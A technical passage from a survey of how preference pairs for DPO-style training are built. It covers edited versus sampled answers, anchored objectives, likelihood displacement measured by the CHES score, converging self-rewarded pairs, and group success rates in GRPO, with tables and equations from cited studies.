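| Judged answers of other models | Better of two | Worse of two | 18% | 1,203 | 2.70 |
| Stronger model's answers | GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 | 2.45 |

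"Shared tokens" is the number of tokens found in both answers divided by the number found in either. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other. Edit distance is low for the third set partly because those answers are shorter.

The gains are in percentage points on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% before this training, and the best model closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo.

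The most informative comparison is between the first and last sets. In both, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Llama the rejected one, but the chosen answer was a revision only in the first. Training on the last set lowered Llama's score under all four objectives that compare the two answers, by 1.2 to 6.5 points even at the best checkpoint. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised the score by 2.45 points with the last set, but by only 0.95 with the first. GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers were therefore good to imitate and did harm only when training contrasted them with Llama's, as the credit assignment argument predicts.

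### Anchored objectives

A preference label also doesn't show whether the chosen answer is good. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10. If it trains on pairs in which the chosen answer deserves 8 and the rejected one 6, making the chosen answer more likely could make the model worse. This was a real risk with other models' judged answers, because models weaker than Llama wrote about 80% of the chosen ones.

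Because DPO controls only the difference between the two implied scores, it can raise both answers, lower both, or move them apart. Anchored preference optimization (APO) adds a fixed point, the answer's probability before training, and specifies which side of it each answer should end up on. The two main versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(s_c) + \sigma(s_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(s_c) - \sigma(s_c - s_r)$$

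APO-zero makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. It suits data where the chosen answers are better than what the model usually writes. APO-down reduces the probability of both answers, but reduces that of the rejected answer more. It suits data where even the chosen answers are worse than the model's own.

The results fit this rule. Training on the revised answers with APO-zero raised the model's score by 7.65 points, while APO-down lowered it by 1.05. When the training data came from other models' answers, APO-down raised the score by 2.70 points and APO-zero by only 0.80.

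The anchor weakens the cancellation, however. Under APO-zero, the updates to a shared opening cancel at the first step, and afterwards only while the two scores stay equally far from zero. Under APO-down, they don't cancel at the start. Both scores are zero then, so the two pushes on the chosen answer offset each other, and the first step only lowers the probability of the rejected answer, including every word it shares with the chosen one. In a revised pair, those shared words are the model's own usual wording, which may be a second reason APO-down did so badly on the revisions.

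### How much the experiment supports small edits

If cancellation explained the success of the revised pairs, they should do well with DPO, the objective under which shared openings cancel exactly. They did not. These are the best gains on the June test for every objective, including KTO-pair, which adapts an older method and pushes the chosen answer up, as APO-zero does:

| Objective | Revised own answers | Judged own answers | Judged answers of other models | Stronger model's answers |
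|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 | 4.00 | 1.10 | −5.00 |
| KTO-pair | 2.15 | 2.45 | −1.00 | −1.20 |
| APO-zero | 7.65 | 4.65 | 0.80 | −1.70 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | 3.65 | 2.70 | −6.50 |
| SFT on chosen answers | 0.95 | 0.65 | −1.95 | 2.45 |

The revised pairs won under one of the four objectives that compare answers. Under plain DPO, pairs made by having a judge choose between two of Llama's own answers worked much better than the revised pairs.

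The best-case scores also overstate every method's gain. Each run trained for 18 passes over the data, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the model after each pass and reported the highest score. They used the same test to pick the best objective for each data set. Averaged over the 18 checkpoints, the best gain from revised answers falls from 7.65 to 2.93 points, and the best gain from judged own answers falls from 4.65 to 1.60. Revised answers still lead by 1.3 points. On the August 2024 version of the test, which has different questions, the same comparison gives 4.39 and 3.06, also a lead of 1.3. This lead therefore looks more dependable than the 3-point lead in the best-case scores.

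Training on revised answers did not work better on every kind of test. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as judge and corrects for length, training on the model's own judged answers gained 7.63 points, while training on revised answers gained 5.08. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust this benchmark less because its correction can fail when a model always writes long answers. But the two models had lengthened their answers by similar amounts, 386 and 520 characters, so that problem probably does not explain why revised answers did worse here.

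Even on MixEval-Hard, the advantage was uneven. The model trained on revisions scored 49.2% on the trivia questions, compared with 42.4% for the model trained on its own judged answers. That difference accounts for more than half of the three-point gap between their best scores. The model trained on revisions did worse on the next two largest groups of questions, scoring 39.0% against 42.0% on academic knowledge (MMLU) and 58.7% against 64.3% on reading comprehension (DROP). Llama had scored 43.7% on the academic questions before any of this training.

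The "minimal" revisions also changed much of the text. They shared only 43% of their tokens with the originals, barely more than the 39% shared by two independent Llama samples. In one published example, GPT-4 Turbo corrects a miscounted number of Parisian restaurants from two to three, as intended, but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The four-point difference in shared tokens is a weak explanation for why training on the revisions worked better than training on Llama's own judged answers. The quality of the chosen answers is a more plausible explanation, because a revision by GPT-4 Turbo may be far better than anything Llama writes, while the better of two Llama samples is only slightly better than average.

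*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the general case for that explanation, arguing that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve. In one special case, with $\beta = 1$ and rejected answers sampled from the reference model, the ideal result of DPO is the distribution of the chosen answers, so the contrast with the rejected answers has no effect on it. But quality cannot fully explain the results, because the chosen answers in the harmful fourth set also came from GPT-4 Turbo.

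The revisions' success can't be explained by their being likely answers. Llama gave them low probabilities, as it did GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers, and even after training on the revised pairs it gave its original answers higher probabilities than the revisions. Training on the fresh answers produced almost the same pattern of probabilities, but it made the model worse, while training on the revisions improved it. This is good evidence that similarity within a pair matters separately from the probability of the answers. The best amount of revision is unknown. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest making several versions of the data with increasingly heavy edits, since a smaller edit gives a clearer contrast but usually improves the answer less.

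### Editing a good answer to make it worse

A developer can also start from a correct answer and add a mistake, which is easier than improving a mediocre one. In *VaPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) did this for models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o took reference answers from a public data set and changed only the relevant detail, so that "There are four planes visible in the image" became "There are six planes visible in the image". This produced 30,000 pairs, each with the original as the chosen answer and the damaged copy as the rejected one. People checked 500 of the damaged copies and found that 97% met the requirements.

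The two answers in each of these pairs are much more alike than an answer and its CLAIR revision. Their average edit distance was 6 words, compared with 30 to 97 in four earlier data sets for image models. Neither answer came from the model in training, so the method relies only on the similarity between the two answers.

Plain DPO on these pairs raised average scores on ten benchmarks by 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5 models, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for the stronger Qwen2.5-VL. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone made the models worse, so the gain came from the contrast with the damaged copies. On a test of counting and spatial reasoning, for instance, the larger Qwen2.5-VL model scored 80.1 before training, 69.4 after supervised fine-tuning and 81.1 after DPO.

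Wadhawan and colleagues also trained models on POVID, an earlier data set in which a stronger model wrote flawed answers more freely. Those models did 4 to 6% worse on average. During training, the POVID model soon ranked every pair correctly, while accuracy on the edited pairs rose slowly. The researchers suspect that the POVID model was telling the answers apart by length and style. That fits the credit assignment argument, though POVID also differed from the edited pairs in the mistakes it contained.

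The contrast can be narrower still if the loss covers only the words that differ. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained models to check the claims in a long text by searching for evidence and marking each claim as supported or unsupported. When a model had found enough evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion, they copied its entire record of searches and notes, corrected only the wrong verdicts, and used the copy as the chosen answer. Two independent attempts would also have differed in their searches, so DPO might have rewarded one way of searching when only the verdict was wrong.

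Zheng and colleagues write that identical tokens cancel in such a pair, but this is exactly true only up to the first corrected verdict, because the tokens after it have different contexts. Their loss avoids the problem by counting only the tokens that state verdicts. They also balanced the corrections, with 405 pairs that change "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 that do the opposite, because a one-sided set could have taught the model to reject everything.

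After training on these 794 pairs, a model based on Qwen2.5-7B accepted 34.2% of unsupported claims, down from 38.5%. Its overall score on both kinds of claim rose slightly, from 71.8 to 72.3. The result shows that very narrow pairs can work, but the researchers did not test whether they work better than ordinary ones.

### Pairs from human edits

Edits meant to improve an answer are less reliable than edits meant to damage it. In *PopAlign*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked a chat model with 34 billion weights to refine its own first answers, then had two automatic judges compare 200 of the resulting pairs. GPT-4 preferred the refined answer in 55.5% of them and a smaller judge in 50.5%, so labeling the refined answer as better would have been wrong for many pairs. A model does better when it has a specific fault to fix. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), language models rewrote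 problem passages in paragraphs they had generated. Expert readers ranked both these versions and versions edited by professional writers above the originals.

People already make such edits when they use AI to draft emails or code, and each one produces a pair without any extra labeling. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, ask when a developer may treat the edited text as the winner of a comparison that nobody made. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$. They assume that users favour edits towards better text in a fixed proportion:

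$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The same two texts can form a pair in two ways: the model writes $y$ and the user changes it to $y'$, or the reverse. The share of cases in which $y'$ is the edited version is then

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, q(y \mid y')} = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

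with the prompt left out for brevity. This is the Bradley–Terry rule on which DPO relies, so under the assumption an edit carries the same kind of information as a judged comparison. The analysis also assumes that a user has some chance of turning any draft directly into the ideal answer. That is hard to square with small edits, which usually leave most of a weak draft in place.

Misra and colleagues compare three ways to train on user edits. Supervised fine-tuning on the edited text works well if users fix everything wrong with the draft. If they fix only the worst parts, a preference pair is safer, because it trains the model to prefer the edit to the draft without treating the edit as ideal. Reinforcement learning can use the amount of editing as a penalty. No method is best for every user, so the researchers trained a model with each one, and another with a mixture of losses, and used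 an algorithm to learn from new edits which model to choose. In tests with simulated users, this beat any single source of feedback.

The first two uses can also be combined in sequence. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) used human corrections of machine translations and got the best results from supervised fine-tuning on the corrections followed by preference training. Preference training alone can make a correction more likely than the original while leaving both very unlikely, so fine-tuning comes first to make the corrections likely enough to appear in the model's output.

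*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of edit size. Annotators read pairs of long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, highlighted the passages they disliked, gave reasons and chose the better answer. This took only 9% longer than choosing alone. Llama then revised the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, producing a chain of versions, each slightly better than the last. The researchers trained Llama on different pairs from these chains and compared the results using Elo ratings (higher is better) based on judgments by people and an automatic judge.

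| Training pairs | Number | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked by annotators | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and version with the first repair | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and version with all repairs | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring versions, a sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

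The 169-point lead over ranked samples corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. Part of the lead may come from the training procedure, because the models that used repairs first had supervised fine-tuning on the fully repaired answers. But this fine-tuning alone did not improve the original model.

Smaller edits gave no clear advantage. With 277 pairs each, training on single repairs from anywhere in the chain worked almost as well as training on complete rewrites, or slightly better, depending on the kind of judge. Training on only the first repair in each answer worked worse than either, even though those edits were as small as the other single repairs. Variety in what the edits fix therefore seems to matter more than their size.

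The choice of objective mattered again. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four objectives on each kind of pair, and APO-down did best on all the repaired pairs. APO-zero would have been the choice under the rule from the CLAIR experiment, since the repaired answers were supposed to be better than the model's own. Plain DPO, which had worked well on the damaged image descriptions, sometimes made the model degenerate when it trained on single repairs.

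## When the two answers in a pair are too similar

When two answers differ by a small, well-aimed edit, it is clear what the model should learn from them, but two answers can also be too similar. If they are equally good, a judgment between them provides little information. If the model represents them in nearly the same way, training can make both less likely, including the better one. If a model trains on its own answers for several rounds, its best and worst answers become more alike, so it learns less each round. Closeness here means similarity between the two answers in a pair, and its effect depends on whether they are similar in quality, wording or internal representation.

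### How much one label reveals

Suppose two answers differ by $x$ in a single feature, such as how fully they answer the question. An answer's score is the feature times an unknown weight $w$, and we want to learn $w$ from a judge's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks the answer with more of the feature with probability $\sigma(wx)$. Let $h$ be 1 if that happens and 0 if not. The log-probability of the label changes with $w$ at the rate $x\,(h - \sigma(wx))$. The variance of this rate is the label's Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown number:

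$$I(x) = x^2\, \sigma(wx)\,\big(1 - \sigma(wx)\big)$$

With $n$ labels, the best estimate of $w$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. If the true weight is 1, the formula gives these values:

| Difference $x$ | Better answer wins | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 1,130 |

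A comparison gives little information about the weight when the difference between the answers is small, because the judge's choice is close to random whatever the weight is. It also gives little when the difference is very large, because the better answer wins almost every time. The information peaks at $x = 2.4$, where the better answer wins about 92% of the time.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the many-feature version of this formula to choose which pairs people should label. It compares an overly easy pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's skill. In tests with three open models and two datasets, selection rules based on the formula were among the strongest and most stable of the eight compared.

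The best score difference between the two answers depends on what we want to estimate. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a label gives the most information about the score difference itself when the answers are nearly tied. If the judge may also have a constant bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, we have to estimate that bias along with the weight. The best difference is then 1.54, where the better answer wins 82% of the time, according to a classical result in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015).

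The calculation ignores that real answers differ in many features at once, that nobody knows the weights in advance, and that judges make mistakes the Bradley–Terry model does not describe. It also covers only what a label reveals about scores, not how training on that label changes a policy. Finally, $x$ does not depend on how similar the wording is. "The answer is 408" and "The answer is 418" differ by one token but are far apart in correctness. The argument therefore counts against pairs of nearly equal quality, but not against pairs merely because one answer is an edit of the other.

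### How training can make the better answer less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two implied scores, so it can improve while both answers lose probability. Suppose a model gives the chosen and rejected answers a 10% probability each, and training reduces these to 5% and 0.1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.52. But the better answer is now half as likely, and almost 15% of the total probability has moved to answers that nobody compared.

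Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They first looked for it in the simplest setting they could build. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to output a single token indicating agreement or disagreement. They first trained the model on the chosen tokens with supervised fine-tuning, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

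| Model | Training pair | Chosen token's probability | Tokens with another meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |

In the last row, the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". In the other three rows, the two tokens in the pair meant nearly the same thing, and training on them made opposite answers more likely.

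Earlier papers had attributed displacement to small models, long answers, large datasets or the initial fine-tuning. This experiment used a single prompt and one-token answers, and one of its models had eight billion weights. Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning.

### The geometry behind displacement

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector $W_z$ of its own, and the token's raw score is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. For one-token answers $c$ (chosen) and $r$ (rejected), the softmax denominator cancels in the comparison:

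$$\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) = (W_c - W_r) \cdot h$$

A training step widens this gap by moving $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$. This changes the score of every token $z$ by an amount proportional to $W_z \cdot (W_c - W_r)$, so another token's score can rise more than the chosen token's.

Suppose a model's tokens lie along a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it in the direction $-1 - (-2) = +1$, towards agreement. A step of size 1 raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the scores of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2.

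| | "Yes" | "No" | "Never" | Ratio of "No" to "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 17 |
| After one step | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 46 |
| After two steps | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 126 |

The ratio improves just as DPO demands, and the model ends up saying "Yes".

This toy version moves only the hidden vector. Real training also changes the token vectors, and this change pushes the chosen token up. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden vector stayed fixed, the chosen token could never lose probability. Their proof weakens an earlier explanation, the squeezing effect, in which pushing a rejected token down moves its probability mostly to tokens that are already likely, making the chosen answer less likely. In the fixed-vector setting where the effect was first derived, the upward push on the chosen token always at least offsets this loss.

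For longer answers, write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the weights along $g_c - g_r$, so to a first approximation the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r$$

The first term is how much raising the chosen answer increases its probability. The second is how much lowering the rejected answer reduces the chosen answer's probability, and it is large when the same weight changes affect both answers. If the two answers are identical, the terms cancel and the update has no effect. The chosen answer loses probability only if the rejected answer's gradient overlaps with its own and is larger in the shared direction.

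Razin and colleagues derive a cheaper measure with the same structure. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model produces while reading the chosen answer, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

In the full derivation, each product of two hidden vectors has a coefficient between −2 and 2. These coefficients were mostly positive in practice, so the score sets them all to 1. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

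To test it, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. For every model tested, the chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher CHES scores. In the lowest-scoring groups, they gained probability. Edit distance, which an earlier paper had proposed as the warning sign, did not predict displacement. When the researchers grouped pairs by edit distance instead, the chosen answers gained probability in almost every group.

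In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. In current models, almost any two hidden vectors have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. The researchers therefore filtered data with a version of the score that averages the hidden vectors instead of adding them up.

### Refusal training that produced compliance

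The most worrying result comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. This is the on-policy procedure from the original DPO paper, and both answers in each pair were likely outputs for the model.

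The models already refused most of these requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training a model to prefer one refusal over the other made both less likely. DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models showed similar drops on requests held out from training. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a tradeoff between safety and usefulness doesn't explain the drops.

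The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, and DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when they kept more. Most of the pairs they kept contained one refusal and one non-refusal, so a developer who knows which answers are refusals could probably get much of the benefit by discarding pairs in which both answers are refusals or neither is.

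DPO also worked without displacement on answers that other models had written and people had labeled. Unlike in most of the experiments on fresh samples, these pairs did better than the model's own, because the model's samples were too similar to each other to provide the contrast that the training needed.

Razin and colleagues do not claim that every use of DPO has this problem. DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless when many answers would be acceptable. Mathematics is riskier because most other answers to a problem are wrong. Their theory covers only the immediate effect of an update, and they did not test whether CHES filtering helps outside safety training.

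In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took a single DPO step on one pair, and the chosen answer gained probability as intended. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen answers lost probability. They attribute this to similarities between answers in different pairs, which let one pair's update affect another's. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) follows training for longer and finds that the rejected answer's probability falls throughout, while the chosen answer's rises slowly at first and then declines, so an early check can miss the decline.

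*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that DPO on Pythia-410M lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.9, which made a typical chosen answer about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of rejected answers fell by 26.4, so the margin between the two still grew by more than 14.

### Remedies in the loss function

Filtering discards data, so most of the proposed fixes change the loss instead. The simplest adds a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen answer. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), such a term kept the chosen answers' implied score between −0.07 and 0.05, while the rejected answers' score fell to −14.2. Training still worked almost entirely by lowering the rejected answers' score.

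Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push on the rejected answer. They found near-duplicates in UltraFeedback, including one pair in which both answers were simply "Female." Their loss multiplies the rejected answer's implied score by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_c - f\, s_r\big)$$

Compared with ordinary DPO, one step then changes the chosen answer's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\, g_c \cdot g_r$. This helps whenever the dot product of the two gradients is positive, as it was in 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. But the method also makes the margin between the two answers smaller, so the researchers recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. With Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, the method could beat DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and it consistently beat DPO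 in a separate comparison of win rates.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push against the rejected answer only once that answer has become very unlikely, on the grounds that suppressing it further teaches the model little and can still shift probability to the wrong outputs. This addresses a different problem from similarity, since a rejected answer can be very unlikely without resembling the chosen one.

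Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, replace DPO's loss with one that treats the two answers separately. With $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$ for the factors by which training has multiplied their probabilities, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIO}} = \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\rho_c}\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + \rho_c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + \rho_r)$$

The loss term for the chosen answer is lowest at $\rho_c = 2$, when training has doubled that answer's probability. Lowering the probabilities of both answers together therefore no longer reduces the loss. In the experiments, this loss prevented the late decline in the chosen answers' probability, and results on reasoning and mathematics matched or beat those of other methods.

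Two papers from 2026 continue work on the problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* derives DPO-like losses from alternatives to the KL divergence. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* treats pairs whose two answers look alike to the model as noisy data. Its method tests small random changes to the model's weights to find ones that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

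However, keeping the chosen answer likely does not guarantee a better model. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on pairs of its own solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, using DPO and 19 alternatives, with five runs each. The alternatives included DPOP and Cal-DPO, both designed to stop the chosen answer's probability from falling, and a form of APO. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found that none of the 19 was significantly more accurate than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%. The only significant difference was that a method called SimPO scored 11.5 points lower.

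Li ran each method only five times, and an alternative that led by four points still missed the corrected significance threshold. Li measured accuracy, not displacement. The rankings also changed with model size, and SimPO was the best method tested at seven billion weights. The study is still a good reason to doubt that a new loss will fix poor results on an ordinary dataset. It is weaker evidence about datasets full of near-duplicates, where the remedies have the most to correct.

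### When a model's best and worst answers converge

Even when the two answers in each pair differ clearly at first, the contrast can shrink over repeated rounds of training. In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them itself. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO, then repeats the process. As the model improves, its lowest-scoring answers improve too, which can bring them closer in quality to the highest-scoring ones.

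Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Over four rounds, the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike. In the one-feature model above, shrinking a difference of 2.4 to a ninth of its size would cut the information in each label about 25-fold.

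They also offer a mathematical explanation. If $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the model's representations of the two answers, then under a smoothness assumption

$$\|g_c - g_r\| \le C\, \|h_c - h_r\|$$

for some constant $C$. The left-hand side is the size of the direction term in the DPO update, so the update shrinks to nothing as the representations converge. In the refusal experiment the update remained large enough to do harm, whereas here it fades away.

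The bound describes a limit, and the training did not collapse. Self-rewarding raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 in every round, from 13.3% after the first to 19.9% after the fourth. Optimizers such as AdamW rescale small gradients, so when the model's scores no longer separate better answers from worse ones, training may continue with updates of ordinary size based on labels that are mostly noise. Replacing the model's own scores with those of a 13-billion-parameter judge improved the results considerably, which suggests that poor labels were part of the problem.

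The proposed fix takes the rejected answers from the past and the chosen ones from a possible future:

1. The current model and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
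4. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it takes its place.
5. The current model, not the temporary one, trains on the improved pairs.

Each round needs two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 8B after the last round, judged by GPT-4o:

| Training | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
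|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.9 | 8.8 |
| With rejected answers from the original model | 4 | 25.7 | 13.4 |
| With future chosen answers as well | 2 | 27.9 | 14.6 |

For the same number of DPO runs, most of the gain came from the old rejected answers. Using them also takes less compute than the rest of the method, since it requires no temporary model.

The gain on AlpacaEval ranged from close to zero for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 12.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral 7B gained 5.1 points and Llama 3.1 70B gained 3.1. Llama 3.1 8B also improved slightly on tasks outside the training data, scoring 56.3% on grade-school mathematics compared with 55.0% after self-rewarding.

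This result qualifies the earlier suggestion that the rejected answer should come from the current model. The original model's answers are less typical of what the current model writes, but here the clearer contrast mattered more. After many rounds, the original model's mistakes could become so unlikely that suppressing them further would teach the current model nothing. Four rounds are too few to tell whether this happens.

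### Why edited pairs can still work

Pairs that differ only by a small edit can work despite these failures, partly because a small edit can make a large difference to quality, as with 408 and 418. Two refusals, by contrast, can share almost no words and still be equally good.

Edit distance is also a poor predictor of displacement, as the experiment with CHES showed. If two answers of equal length differ in one word, $H_c$ and $H_r$ are almost the same and the score is close to zero. A longer rejected answer that the model represents in a similar way can score far higher, even if its wording is very different. But a score near zero doesn't guarantee that a pair is safe, because two dissimilar answers of the same length would usually score well below zero. Razin and colleagues mostly ranked ordinary pairs that nobody had deliberately edited, so their result does not show that edited pairs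 are harmless.

Some pairs with nearly the same content do harm the model. *ChainPrune* (2026) describes training a model to prefer a short chain of reasoning to a longer one with redundant steps. The two chains can apply identical mathematics, and both DPO and SimPO made the model's reasoning worse. The paper attributes this to coupling between the two answers' gradients, which makes their probabilities rise or fall together. The rejected chain is also the longer one, as in many of the high-scoring pairs in UltraFeedback.

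The training objective also matters. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of its answers, Llama improved little with plain DPO and a lot with APO-zero. They tracked the implied scores on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. Under DPO, the scores first rose, as they did under APO-zero, and then fell, as they did under APO-down. The revisions were better than what Llama usually wrote, so a loss that made them less likely would have wasted much of what Llama could have learned from them.

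Displacement may therefore explain DPO's weak result on the revisions, but the experiment did not test this. The scores followed the same course when Llama trained on judged pairs of its own answers, yet DPO did well there. One possible reason is that the better of two Llama answers is only slightly better than Llama's usual answers, so making it somewhat less likely does little harm. One could test the displacement explanation directly by training on the revisions with DPO, stopping before the chosen answers' scores begin to fall, and checking whether the gap to APO-zero closes.

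## When answers from other models teach more

Comparing a model's own answers also helps little if none of them is good. A judge can still pick the better of two poor answers, but that choice doesn't show the model what a good answer looks like. People or other models can provide a good answer. Closeness here mainly refers to whether the model being trained wrote the answers, though some of the studies also measure how likely that model is to produce them.

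### Groups that all succeed or all fail

The earlier count of useful pairs extends to larger groups of samples. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success and at least one failure among $G$ independent attempts is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
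| 1% or 99% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 6% |

The formula gives the same result for success rates of 1% and 99%, even though a model at 99% has almost nothing left to learn and a model at 1% has a great deal. At a 1% success rate, 92% of the model's groups of eight attempts contain only failures.

The reinforcement-learning method GRPO relies on differences in reward within a group of attempts. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, if all attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. If one succeeds, its advantage is about 2.5 and each failure's is −0.35. If four succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.94 and each failure −0.94. *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that the squared advantages add up to 7 with either one success or four, so by that measure a single success provides as much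 signal as an even split.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training without any contrast between right and wrong answers to the same problem. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 190 mathematics problems that it had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

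*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that model checkpoints performed worse when they had no correct attempt on a larger share of problems (correlation −0.86). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model will fail more problems whatever made it worse.

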